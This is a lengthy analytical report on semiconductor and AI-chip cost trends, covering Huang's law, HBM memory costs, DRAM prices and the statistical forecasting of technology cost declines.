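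Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit with two possible values. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating point in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024. At that pace it would reach one bit in 2028, if models could still work with such crude numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains will continue.

Nvidia has also taken resources from other kinds of arithmetic. The speed of its top chips in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked with the H100 in 2022, so its newest chips are worse for those simulations. By 2025 AMD's best accelerator was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 64-bit arithmetic.

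### Huang's law

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than the pace of Moore's law. Epoch tested a version in 2022 in which GPU speed rises 25-fold every five years, which is 90% a year or a doubling every 1.08 years. The claim does not cover price.

| Comparison | Huang's law predicts | Actual gain at 16 bits | Actual gain in each chip's shortest format |
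|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to B300, nine years | 328-fold | 106-fold | 660-fold |
| V100 to B300, eight years | 172-fold | 18-fold | 112-fold |

The law holds over the full nine years only if an operation on 4-bit numbers is counted as equal to one on 16-bit numbers. If the period starts one year later, after Tensor Cores arrived, the law fails even with 4-bit operations counted this way. The 16-bit speed of these chips has doubled every 1.9 years since 2017, about the classic pace for transistor counts.

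Broader samples of chips also contradict Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, using 32-bit speeds for older chips that had no 16-bit circuits. They criticised versions of Huang's law that mix number formats across a few recent chips, and said this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Rahman (2024) reported an even slower rate in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

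### Production cost, purchase price and rent

Nvidia charges several times what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a gross margin of about 80% on the chip, and so a price of about $32,000. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, Tom's Hardware reported, though he later added that prices would vary because Nvidia sells whole systems.

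The 80% figure overstates Nvidia's profit because Epoch AI leaves out research and software costs, and because most Blackwell chips reach customers inside larger systems that probably have lower margins. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* gives a gross margin of 75% for the company as a whole.

A chip's price is its production cost divided by (1 − m), where m is the gross margin, so a small change in a high margin has a large effect on the price. If Nvidia's margin on a chip that costs $6,400 to make fell from 80% to 50%, the price would drop from $32,000 to $12,800, and speed per dollar would rise 2.5-fold without any technical progress.

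Profit margins also distort comparisons between companies. In Epoch's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. An outside buyer of TPUs would probably get a much smaller advantage.

Rental prices can move differently from both production cost and purchase price. They have to cover the chip, the server around it, electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and they also depend on how many chips are free. The H100 shows this well because the chip itself has not changed since 2022:

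| Date | Price of an H100 | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30,000 | Purchase, Epoch estimate |
| 2025 | $26,000 | Purchase, Epoch estimate |
| July 2026 | $25,000–35,000 | Purchase, advertised |
| October 2025 | $1.70 an hour | Rent, one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 an hour | Rent, one-year contract |
| October 2026 | $2.74 an hour | Rent, index of actual transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 an hour | Rent, median advertised rate |

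The advertised purchase prices come from Spheron, a GPU rental company. The contract rents come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which reported that capacity for immediate rental had sold out in early 2026. The October 2026 rents come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Contract rents rose 38% in five months, so a renter's dollar bought 28% less computing on the same chip. Based on the transaction index, rents appear to have risen roughly 60% over the year to October, but the index isn't directly comparable with one-year contracts. At $2.74 an hour, a year of continuous rental costs $24,000, almost as much as the chip cost to buy in 2025.

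The rise may already be reversing. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within a few weeks.

Purchase prices were still rising. Nvidia told large customers in August to expect increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027 because memory had become more expensive, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026).

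### What an accelerator costs to make

The logic chip is one of the cheaper parts of an accelerator. Epoch assumes that a wafer for the B200 costs $17,000 and that 60% of the dies on it work. About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so a working die costs about $440. The B200 needs two, which make up about $870 of its $6,400 production cost. Its 192 gigabytes of HBM cost about $2,900, at $15 a gigabyte. Packaging, which joins the dies and the memory, costs another $1,100. The rest covers power delivery, the circuit board, final assembly and parts lost when a finished package fails its tests.

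Epoch AI also estimated each component's share of the cost across all accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, weighted by how many of each were produced. The ranges show how much each share would change if that component's cost were at the low or high end of its estimate.

| Component | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
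| Logic chips | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

These shares cover only the accelerator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* excludes the server's main processor, networking, cooling and the building. The estimates also depend on HBM prices, which are uncertain because, as Stanford notes, HBM has no public spot market.

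HBM's share of component spending rose mainly because designers put more of it on each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, a B200 has 192 and a B300 about 270. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

HBM makes up 63% of the cost of producing an accelerator, so its price now affects that cost far more than the price of transistors does. Halving the cost of the logic chips would cut the production cost by only 6.5%, whereas doubling the price of HBM would raise it by 63%.

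How much an increase in HBM prices affects buyers depends on Nvidia's margin. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $2,900 more to make. If Nvidia added only that amount to a $32,000 price, the price would rise by 9%. To keep its margin at 80%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by 45%.

### Memory's share of cloud companies' spending

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. The DRAM part appears to include HBM, because TrendForce names rising HBM prices as a main reason for the increase in 2027. TrendForce doesn't list the companies, give the total in dollars or explain how it values memory bought as part of an Nvidia chip.

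HBM alone could not account for a share as large as 47%. According to Epoch, the four chip designers used about $32 billion of HBM in 2025, while buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips. HBM was therefore about a sixth of the purchase price, but more than half of the production cost. Most of the 47% would have to come from ordinary server memory and flash drives. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise during 2026 by about 270% for server DRAM and about 235% for data-centre flash drives.

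The 2027 figure is hard to reconcile with another forecast from the same month. TrendForce expects the companies' capital spending to grow 50% in 2027. If memory's share also rises from 47% to 68%, their spending on memory must grow 117% (1.5 × 0.68/0.47 = 2.17). But Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide memory revenue would grow only 28%, from $837 billion to $1,076 billion.

Suppose large cloud companies buy half of the world's memory by value in 2026, or about $419 billion. Their capital spending would have to total about $890 billion for memory to be 47% of it. In 2027 they would spend about $908 billion on memory, or 84% of Gartner's world total. All other buyers, including makers of phones, PCs and cars, would have to cut their memory spending by 60%, from $419 billion to $167 billion.

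TrendForce's own assumptions come closer to supporting its estimate. It expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, to grow 27% in 2027, so the average price would have to rise 71% for spending to grow 117%. It says HBM contract prices could rise 70% to 140%. Its contract price estimates imply that conventional DRAM would cost about 27% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, even if the price stayed at its late-2026 level all year.

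The two firms therefore seem to disagree about the size of the memory market in 2027. The 47% is possible if capital spending is not far above $890 billion, but the 68% requires either a much larger market than Gartner expects or a collapse in everyone else's purchases. TrendForce says cloud companies may raise their capital spending further or put less memory in each system. The second response would lower the share.

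### Computing speed has outgrown memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's chips has grown much faster than the capacity of their memory or its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver each second.

| Measure | Growth per year, all data-centre GPUs | Doubling time | Growth per year, top GPU of each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% | 1.3 years |
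| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 23% | 3.4 years |

The prices of the top chips rose almost as fast as their memory capacity and bandwidth. Capacity per dollar grew only 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6%, so each would take more than 12 years to double. People whose work depends on memory have therefore benefited very little from the improvement in speed per dollar.

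Generating text with a language model is often work of this kind. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for every new token (a word or part of a word). A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. With a single user, the chip therefore does one operation per byte read.

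A B300 can perform about 280 such operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so serving one user would use less than 1% of its arithmetic circuits. The operator can serve many users at once and reuse each weight for all of them. Keeping the B300 fully busy would take about 280 users, compared with 29 for the P100. But the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation, which takes up more memory capacity and bandwidth as the conversation gets longer.

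Using fewer bits per number reduces the amount of data to read, but it speeds up the B300's arithmetic by a larger factor. At 4 bits, the same calculation gives about 440 users.

Better systems can use more of their chips' peak speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the B200 with a GB300 system of 72 linked GPUs on a large language model. When each user received 63 tokens a second, the GB300 system produced 102% more output per dollar. Epoch's figures, based on peak speed and chip prices, give an advantage of 32%. Linking more GPUs probably explains much of the difference, because each one holds a smaller part of the model and has more memory left for users.

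According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Peak speed per dollar can therefore understate progress for some buyers, as well as overstate it for others.

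## Why some of these trends broke and others lasted

Most of these trends slowed because makers had been shrinking one feature, that feature neared a physical limit, and no cheap alternative was ready. Where trends lasted, makers had more ways to improve the technology. DRAM prices rose in 2025 and 2026 mainly because of market conditions.

| Measure | Steady progress | Yearly change before | Yearly change after | Immediate cause of the break | What took over |
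|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2010 | +42% | +31% (to 2022) | Features shrank more slowly, and chips reached the largest printable size | Several dies in one package |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | +30% | +2.5% | Heat, once voltage stopped falling | More cores |
| DRAM price before 2025 | 1957–2010 | −36% to −40% | −12% to −15% | Capacitors became too tall and thin to shrink cheaply | Nothing yet |
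| DRAM price, 2025–26 | 2010–2025 | −12% to −15% | Sixfold rise in five quarters | AI demand outran supply | Nothing yet |
| Hard disk density | 1956 to about 2010 | +44% (to 2005) | +11% | Smaller magnetic grains lost their data, and the next recording method came 14 years late | More platters, then heat-assisted recording |
| Flash bits per chip | 1999–2007 | +100% | +23% | Cells held too few electrons and disturbed their neighbours | Stacked layers of cells |
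| AI chip speed per dollar | 2006–2025 | +33% (to 2021) | +49% (2023–2025, different measure) | No break so far | Matrix circuits and shorter numbers |

The next table shows how well six explanations account for what happened in each case, whether the trend broke or lasted.

| Explanation | Accounts for | Accounts for in part | Does not account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit on the feature being shrunk | Clock speed, DRAM before 2025, hard disks, flash | Transistor counts | DRAM 2025–26, AI chips |
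| How many other ways to improve were left | Transistor counts, clock speed, DRAM before 2025, flash, AI chips | Hard disks | DRAM 2025–26 |
| Each step costs more than it saves | DRAM before 2025 | Transistor counts, flash | Clock speed, hard disks, DRAM 2025–26, AI chips |
| Few makers and inelastic demand | DRAM 2025–26 | DRAM before 2025, hard disks | Transistor counts, clock speed, flash, AI chips |
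| A disaster or other shock | DRAM 2025–26 | Hard disks, flash | Transistor counts, clock speed, DRAM before 2025, AI chips |
| A price depends on markets and a count does not | DRAM 2025–26 | Transistor counts | Clock speed, DRAM before 2025, hard disks, flash, AI chips |

### Physical limits and the ways around them

Magnetic tape provides a test of the first explanation, that hard disks slowed because their bits had become too small. Tape also stores bits as magnetised patches, but much larger ones. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, put the densest tape on sale at about 20 gigabits per square inch and the densest hard disk at about 2,130. If the explanation is right, tape density should have kept growing faster than disk density, and from 2012 to 2025 it grew 19% a year while disk density grew 8.5%. Rosenthal makes the same point about tape's large bits in *Library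 of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), though he suspects that tape has also slowed since 2017.

Some trends, however, continued after reaching a physical limit. Flash makers stopped shrinking flat cells at around 15 nanometres, but density kept growing about 30% a year because they stacked the cells. Transistor counts also kept rising after transistors reached limits on voltage and insulator thickness in the early 2000s.

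McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled why some designs are easier to improve than others. In their model, a technology's cost is the sum of the costs of its components. Engineers pick a component at random and try a new version, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. They keep the new version only if it lowers the total cost of the components it affects. After many attempts t, the cost falls roughly as

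c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the engineers picked, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and changing a component affects no others, ten times as many attempts cut the cost to a tenth. If each change affects three components, the same increase in attempts cuts the cost only to about half.

In real designs, some components have more connections than others. Engineers can improve a component directly or by changing another one that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The component whose easiest route is hardest improves most slowly, so it eventually makes up most of the cost, and the whole technology then improves only as fast as that component does.

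To see the effect of such a bottleneck, suppose a $100 product has two $50 parts, one of which gets 40% cheaper each year and the other 5%. The product's cost falls 22.5% in the first year but only 5.6% in the tenth, even though each part keeps getting cheaper at the same rate.

The DRAM capacitor is probably a bottleneck of this kind, because changing it also affects the amplifier and how often the chip must refresh the cell. Logic designers have had more freedom. In a recent example from *the pace of progress 4 years later*, a LessWrong post on the chip industry's current roadmap, moving the power wiring to the back of a chip makes its circuits smaller without making any line finer.

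Clock speed also fits the idea that a trend lasts longer when there are more ways left to continue it. It had two sources of growth, faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages, and lost both within a few years. AI chips gained from circuits built for matrix arithmetic and from numbers stored in fewer bits while transistors improved slowly. Hard disks fit less well. Their makers had a successor technology in the laboratory for years before they could manufacture it reliably, so having another option was not enough to sustain the trend.

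### When each step costs more than it saves

If a square inch of storage always sold for the same price, the price per bit would halve each time density doubled. The table compares that pattern with Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures for 2012 to 2025. They calculate flash and disk prices as total revenue divided by bits shipped, and use the lowest cartridge price for tape.

| Per year | Density | Price change from density alone | Actual price change | Implied change in price per square inch |
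|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | +31% | −24% | −17% | +9% |
| Hard disks | +8.5% | −8% | −13% | −6% |
| Tape | +19% | −16% | −14% | +2% |

Each square inch of flash became more expensive, which cancelled almost a third of the gain from density. Each square inch of hard disk became cheaper, so rising costs per step can't explain why disk prices fell slowly. Part of the measured fall in disk prices was a recovery from the Thai floods, which had raised prices in 2012. If the 2012 price was 60% too high, the underlying fall was about 10% a year, still slightly more than density alone would give. The comparison is rough because the densities are for the best product on sale, while the flash and disk prices are averages.

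In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) examined transistor figures that Intel showed investors in 2015. Between 2002 and 2012, the silicon area per transistor fell 21% a year, but the cost of processing each square millimetre rose 5% to 8% a year, so the cost per transistor fell 14% to 18% a year. Flamm found it odd that the area shrank by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, and suspected that Intel had reported a trend instead of measurements.

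Chipmakers used to offset rising processing costs by moving to larger wafers, which are cheaper to process per square millimetre. In 2005 Intel expected the next move, from 300 to 450 millimetres, to come with its 22-nanometre generation. The industry never made that move, so chipmakers lost one way to cut costs even though they could still make transistors smaller.

Cost mattered less for clock speed, because even expensive cooling raised speeds only a little and could not restore the old trend. According to Flamm, an IBM mainframe processor with advanced cooling reached 5.5 GHz in 2012. If the trend had continued from 2004, desktop chips would have reached about 31 GHz by then.

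### Makers, shocks and markets

When only a few companies make a product, a shortage can raise its price very sharply, as happened with DRAM in 2025 and 2026. But logic chips kept improving, with rising transistor counts, even as fewer companies made the most advanced ones. According to the consultancy Simon-Kucher, a dozen companies made them in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

Market power is harder to rule out as a cause of the earlier DRAM slowdown. Flamm reports that three companies had 80% to 90% of DRAM sales by 2011. An index of contract prices for Korean DRAM exports fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose about 2% a year over the next five years. Density growth was also slowing, so the timing fits both explanations. But market power would mainly raise makers' margins, and it does not explain why their capacitors became so hard to shrink.

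Shocks are easier to recognise once they have passed, because the old rate should return. Flamm's DRAM price index fell 43% a year in the early 1980s, 25% in the late 1980s and 17% in the early 1990s, then 46% a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes the slower declines to trade disputes over memory chips. The technology kept improving during those years, so prices could fall quickly again afterwards.

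Hard disks did not recover this way after the Thai floods, because density growth had already slowed. The memory slump of 2008 likewise explains only part of the delay in flash.

The AI boom is a shock to demand, so once it passes, DRAM prices should resume the slow decline of the 2010s.

A shortage raises the price of a chip but does not change its number of transistors. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) reported in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that customers could not get enough advanced logic chips, DRAM or flash.

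Prices and transistor counts can also diverge over longer periods. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell about 50% a year in the late 1990s, but only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. Transistor counts on Intel's largest server chips were still doubling every 3.6 years. Another study found no slowdown in Intel's prices after adjusting for quality, but Flamm argues that that study left out chip features that affect the price.

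However, clock speed, disk density and flash capacity are also physical measures, and all three slowed sharply. Speed per dollar in AI chips kept improving, even though it depends on prices.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

A technology approaching a limit often follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L/(1 + ((L − y₀)/y₀)·e^(−kt))

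Here y₀ is the starting value, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The percentage growth rate of y is k(1 − y/L). While y is far below L, this rate is close to k and growth is almost exactly exponential. When y reaches half the ceiling, the rate has fallen by half.

Suppose two technologies start at 1 and initially double every two years (k = 0.347), but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000.

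| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

The three columns stay within 2% of one another for eight years. Measurement error in real data would easily hide that difference and even the 6% gap between the two S-curves in year 12. By year 30, one technology is nearly eight times as good as the other.

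More data does not always make a trend's ceiling easier to predict. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many exact measurements from the exponential part of such a curve would not be enough to estimate its ceiling. Clock speed may have been closer to this kind of curve than to the logistic one. Heat was no obstacle while processors used a few watts, but it quickly became one as they neared the limits of affordable cooling.

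Forecasters can also predict a limit too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the turning point close to the present. They give the example of world oil production, which kept growing past the peaks that forecasters repeatedly predicted. Experts who expected flash to stop at 45 or 300 layers made a similar error, though they reasoned from engineering rather than fitted curves.

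Knowing how a technology works can provide information that its price history lacks. In one test, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its early part, repeating this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, though individual estimates were much less certain than these averages. For chips, the useful knowledge is physical, such as how many gate delays a pipeline stage needs or how many electrons a flash cell holds.

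A long exponential trend may also consist of many short S-curves, as Kurzweil argued. Rosenthal's *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) discusses a model by Ashish Sood and colleagues in which technologies improve in sudden steps with waits between them. For hard disks between 1971 and 2009, the average wait was only 1.25 years, the shortest of any technology they studied, so the steps looked almost like a smooth exponential. Soon afterwards, disk makers were stuck waiting for heat-assisted recording, and a long wait like this looks the same as a permanent limit until a new method arrives.

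### Trends get their names when they are fast

People name a trend when it is impressive, which is often when growth is unusually fast. Growth is then likely to slow even if nothing about the technology changes.

Suppose the prices of twenty technologies all tend to fall 30% a year, with random yearly variation as large as DRAM's (a standard deviation of 0.38 in the logarithm of the price). Over eight years, the fastest decline among the twenty would typically appear to be about 46% a year, purely by chance. Even if someone called that trend a law, the best forecast for the following years would still be a 30% annual fall. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster also had more variable yearly changes, so the risk of mistaking chance for a lasting trend is greatest for the fastest trends.

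A return to an earlier growth rate might explain part of the slowdown in Kryder's law. Disk density grew 37% a year until 1990, then 60% a year until the law got its name in 2005. Growth then fell to about 11%. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 60% back to 37% is only about two fifths of the total. The other three fifths need another cause, such as the instability of small magnetic grains.

Selection is a weaker explanation for Hwang's law. Hwang stated it after only two or three annual doublings, but Samsung then announced five or six more, which would be surprising if the early record had been luck. Selection in naming also can't explain the slowdowns in clock speed and DRAM prices, since neither trend became well known through a law named for it. Selection does affect Huang's law, which looks much better if the comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced matrix circuits.

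Moore's law fits the pattern too. The number of components per chip doubled every year in the period Moore described in 1965, and about every two years from the mid-1970s. According to Mollick, Moore credited Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology with coining the name a year or two before 1977, just as growth was slowing. The 1965 forecast had already failed by then, but Moore's law survived because people also applied the name to the slower rate.

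### Is Moore's law just the survivor?

With enough fast trends, one may last for decades by chance. Suppose each trend has a 50% chance of breaking in each decade. One in 16 would then last 40 years. Among five independent trends, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 28%, and among twenty it is 72%.

Several technologies had impressive cost trends, and the one for transistors was not the fastest. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell 57% a year, hard disks 44%, transistors 39%, DRAM 36% and laser diodes 30%, over periods of 13 to 38 years.

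Moore's law also looked more regular because of choices about which chips to count. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He later explained that no product from those years came close to the complexity that factories could have achieved. Mollick notes that including the chips on sale would have made the line much less regular. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles without explaining the omission, and readers took it as a record of chips in general.

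By the early 1980s, according to Mollick, people had come to treat Moore's Law as a rule about the density of DRAM. If they had kept to that version, they would have seen the law fail in the 2000s, when DRAM capacity began to take much longer than two years to double. But processors became the usual example instead, and their transistor counts were still rising on schedule.

Chance and selective counting explain part of the reputation of Moore's Law, but not the growth, which for about 35 years followed the rate Moore published in 1975.

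### Is Moore's law different in kind?

The argument that Moore's law is special rests on two advantages chipmakers had. They could use larger chips, finer lines, better layouts, new materials and new transistor shapes, so a problem with one did not stop the others. They also coordinated their work. Flamm reports that in the early 1990s the US research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a roadmap to speed up new manufacturing processes. The interval between generations then fell from three years to two. If processing costs per square millimetre stayed constant, that change alone would increase the yearly fall in transistor costs from 21% to almost 30%.

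One view is that Moore's Law helped cause the growth it predicted. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the law was inevitable and that engineers had to keep making it come true. In *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase about economics, "an engine, not a camera".

But the same industry also set shared targets for clock speed and missed them badly. DRAM makers also had roadmaps and strong competition. Coordination can make companies use the available improvements sooner, but it can't create new ones when those run out. Logic chips also weren't the only technology with several ways to improve, since flash makers could add layers and store more bits in each cell.

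The price version of Moore's law has faltered too. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google found the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28-nanometre generation of 2012. The rough estimates from wafer prices given earlier show it falling by 7% to 9% a year, but they assume that every chip on a wafer works. Nvidia's and AMD's decisions at the time support Shah's finding for at least one generation. According to Flamm, both companies skipped the 20-nanometre process and waited five years after their first 28-nanometre graphics chips to move to a newer one.

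The cost of making a transistor may now be rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and will cost roughly $11 at A16, the generation after 2 nanometres. These figures are higher than those based on wafer prices partly because they include the cost of chips that fail. They come from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction than in the exact amounts.

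Moore's law therefore seems to differ from the other trends in degree. Chipmakers had more ways to improve than most. Because the law is about the number of transistors, they could also continue the trend after the savings had shrunk, by spending more on a product to put more transistors in it. But customers still have to be willing to pay for this. Bajarin estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month cost about $16 billion at the 5-nanometre generation and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nanometres. He thinks progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically without demand from AI.

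## How far off extrapolated cost trends have been

Extending past rates of cost decline has given reasonable forecasts for many technologies over a few years, but the errors grow quickly with time. A 2010 forecast of DRAM prices based on the long-run trend would have been ten times too low by 2018 and about 800 times too low by late 2026.

Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to measure the errors in extrapolated cost trends. They picked a past date, made a forecast using only the data up to then, and compared it with what happened.

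### A random walk with drift

The obvious way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past costs. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so a shock stays in the cost unless later ones cancel it.

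Suppose a $100 product usually gets 30% cheaper each year, but a shortage keeps it at $100 for a year when the trend would have taken it to $70. A forecaster using the trend line would expect $49 the following year, while one using the random walk would expect $70.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted trend lines to past costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Their forecast for solar electricity starts with a sudden drop because recent costs were above the trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that starting forecasts from the latest cost instead of the trend line made them more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

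To forecast τ years ahead, they averaged the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplied it by τ and added the result to the latest value of y. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ term comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so τ years of shocks contribute K²τ. The K²τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is the average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the estimate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ².

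The two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. With ten yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, the standard error is K√20, or 4.5K. Unlimited past data would reduce it only to 3.2K. These errors are in natural logarithms, so a standard error of 0.69 means that the cost could easily be double or half the forecast.

### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. For the other 53, they based each hindcast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. They divided each error by K, the volatility estimated from the same five changes, to pool errors for steady products such as beer with those for volatile ones such as DRAM.

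The errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that tend to persist, so that an unusually good year is often followed by another. Such shocks cancel out less. Their extended model adds a share θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

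Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. With θ = 0.63, the model reproduced the size and distribution of the errors.

This agreement is partly built in, because they chose θ = 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value fitted the errors significantly worse. The series may be too short to estimate θ well. But changes in the drift, which the model leaves out, would also make the errors larger.

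Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence that technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though they had fewer hindcasts at those horizons.

As mentioned earlier, faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. Across the 53, the relationship was roughly

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

A technology that gets about 10% cheaper a year (a drift of −0.10) would have a K of about 0.10, and one that gets 36% cheaper a year (a drift of −0.45) would have a K of 0.36. For a ten-year forecast based on 20 yearly changes, the formula for independent shocks gives a 95% range of about a factor of two either side of the forecast for the first technology and about a factor of 16 for the second.

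### What dropping 13 technologies does to the result

The dropped technologies include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Farmer and Lafond chose which to drop by looking at each complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. If a technology's cost fell for several years and then rose again, the whole series might show no significant fall, and they would have dropped it. The test could therefore exclude some of the worst failures of extrapolation.

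Repeating the analysis with random halves of the 53 technologies barely changed the results. But removing technologies at random doesn't show how the results would change if the choice of technologies depended on how they turned out.

Excluding the 13 technologies may have a modest effect on the error formula. Many of them had little trend that could have failed, and a technology that improved for decades before slowing would have stayed in the sample. The exclusion matters more for the general claim that technologies keep getting cheaper, since about one in five of the original 66 showed no clear improvement.

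Those 66 were not a random sample either, because Farmer and Lafond mostly used whatever cost data they could find in published work. Researchers may be more likely to publish data on products that became cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), who used nearly the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, warned of a strong sample bias.

### Forecasting DRAM from 2010

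Farmer and Lafond's DRAM series has 37 yearly prices, and therefore 36 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. For an eight-year forecast from 2010:

- The median forecast is a change of −0.45 × 8 = −3.6 in the logarithm of the price, which is a 37-fold fall.
- The standard error is 0.38 × √(8 + 64/36) = 1.19.

AI Impacts found that the price fell only 15% a year after 2010. Over eight years, that is a 3.7-fold fall, or a change of −1.30 in the logarithm. The forecast was too low by 2.30, which is 1.9 standard errors. If the model were right, the probability of a price at least this far above the forecast would be about 3%. The model with persistent shocks has a larger standard error, 1.59, which raises the probability to about 8%.

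The result was therefore unlikely but not extraordinary under the model, mainly because the forecast was so uncertain. The actual price was just inside the 95% range with independent shocks, which runs from a 3.6-fold fall to a 375-fold fall and would have been of little use to a memory buyer planning a budget.

The comparison depends on which years the DRAM data cover, but the paper gives only the number of years, 37. Commercial DRAM dates from 1970, so that many consecutive yearly prices would end in 2006 or later. The whole dataset ends in 2013, according to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). If the DRAM series includes a few years after 2010, the forecast used some information about the slowdown, and a forecast actually made in 2010 would probably have been further off.

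Inflation does not distort the comparison, because Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies (Farmer & Lafond (2016), 2023b)* gives the unit as 2005 dollars per thousand bits, and AI Impacts also adjusted its prices.

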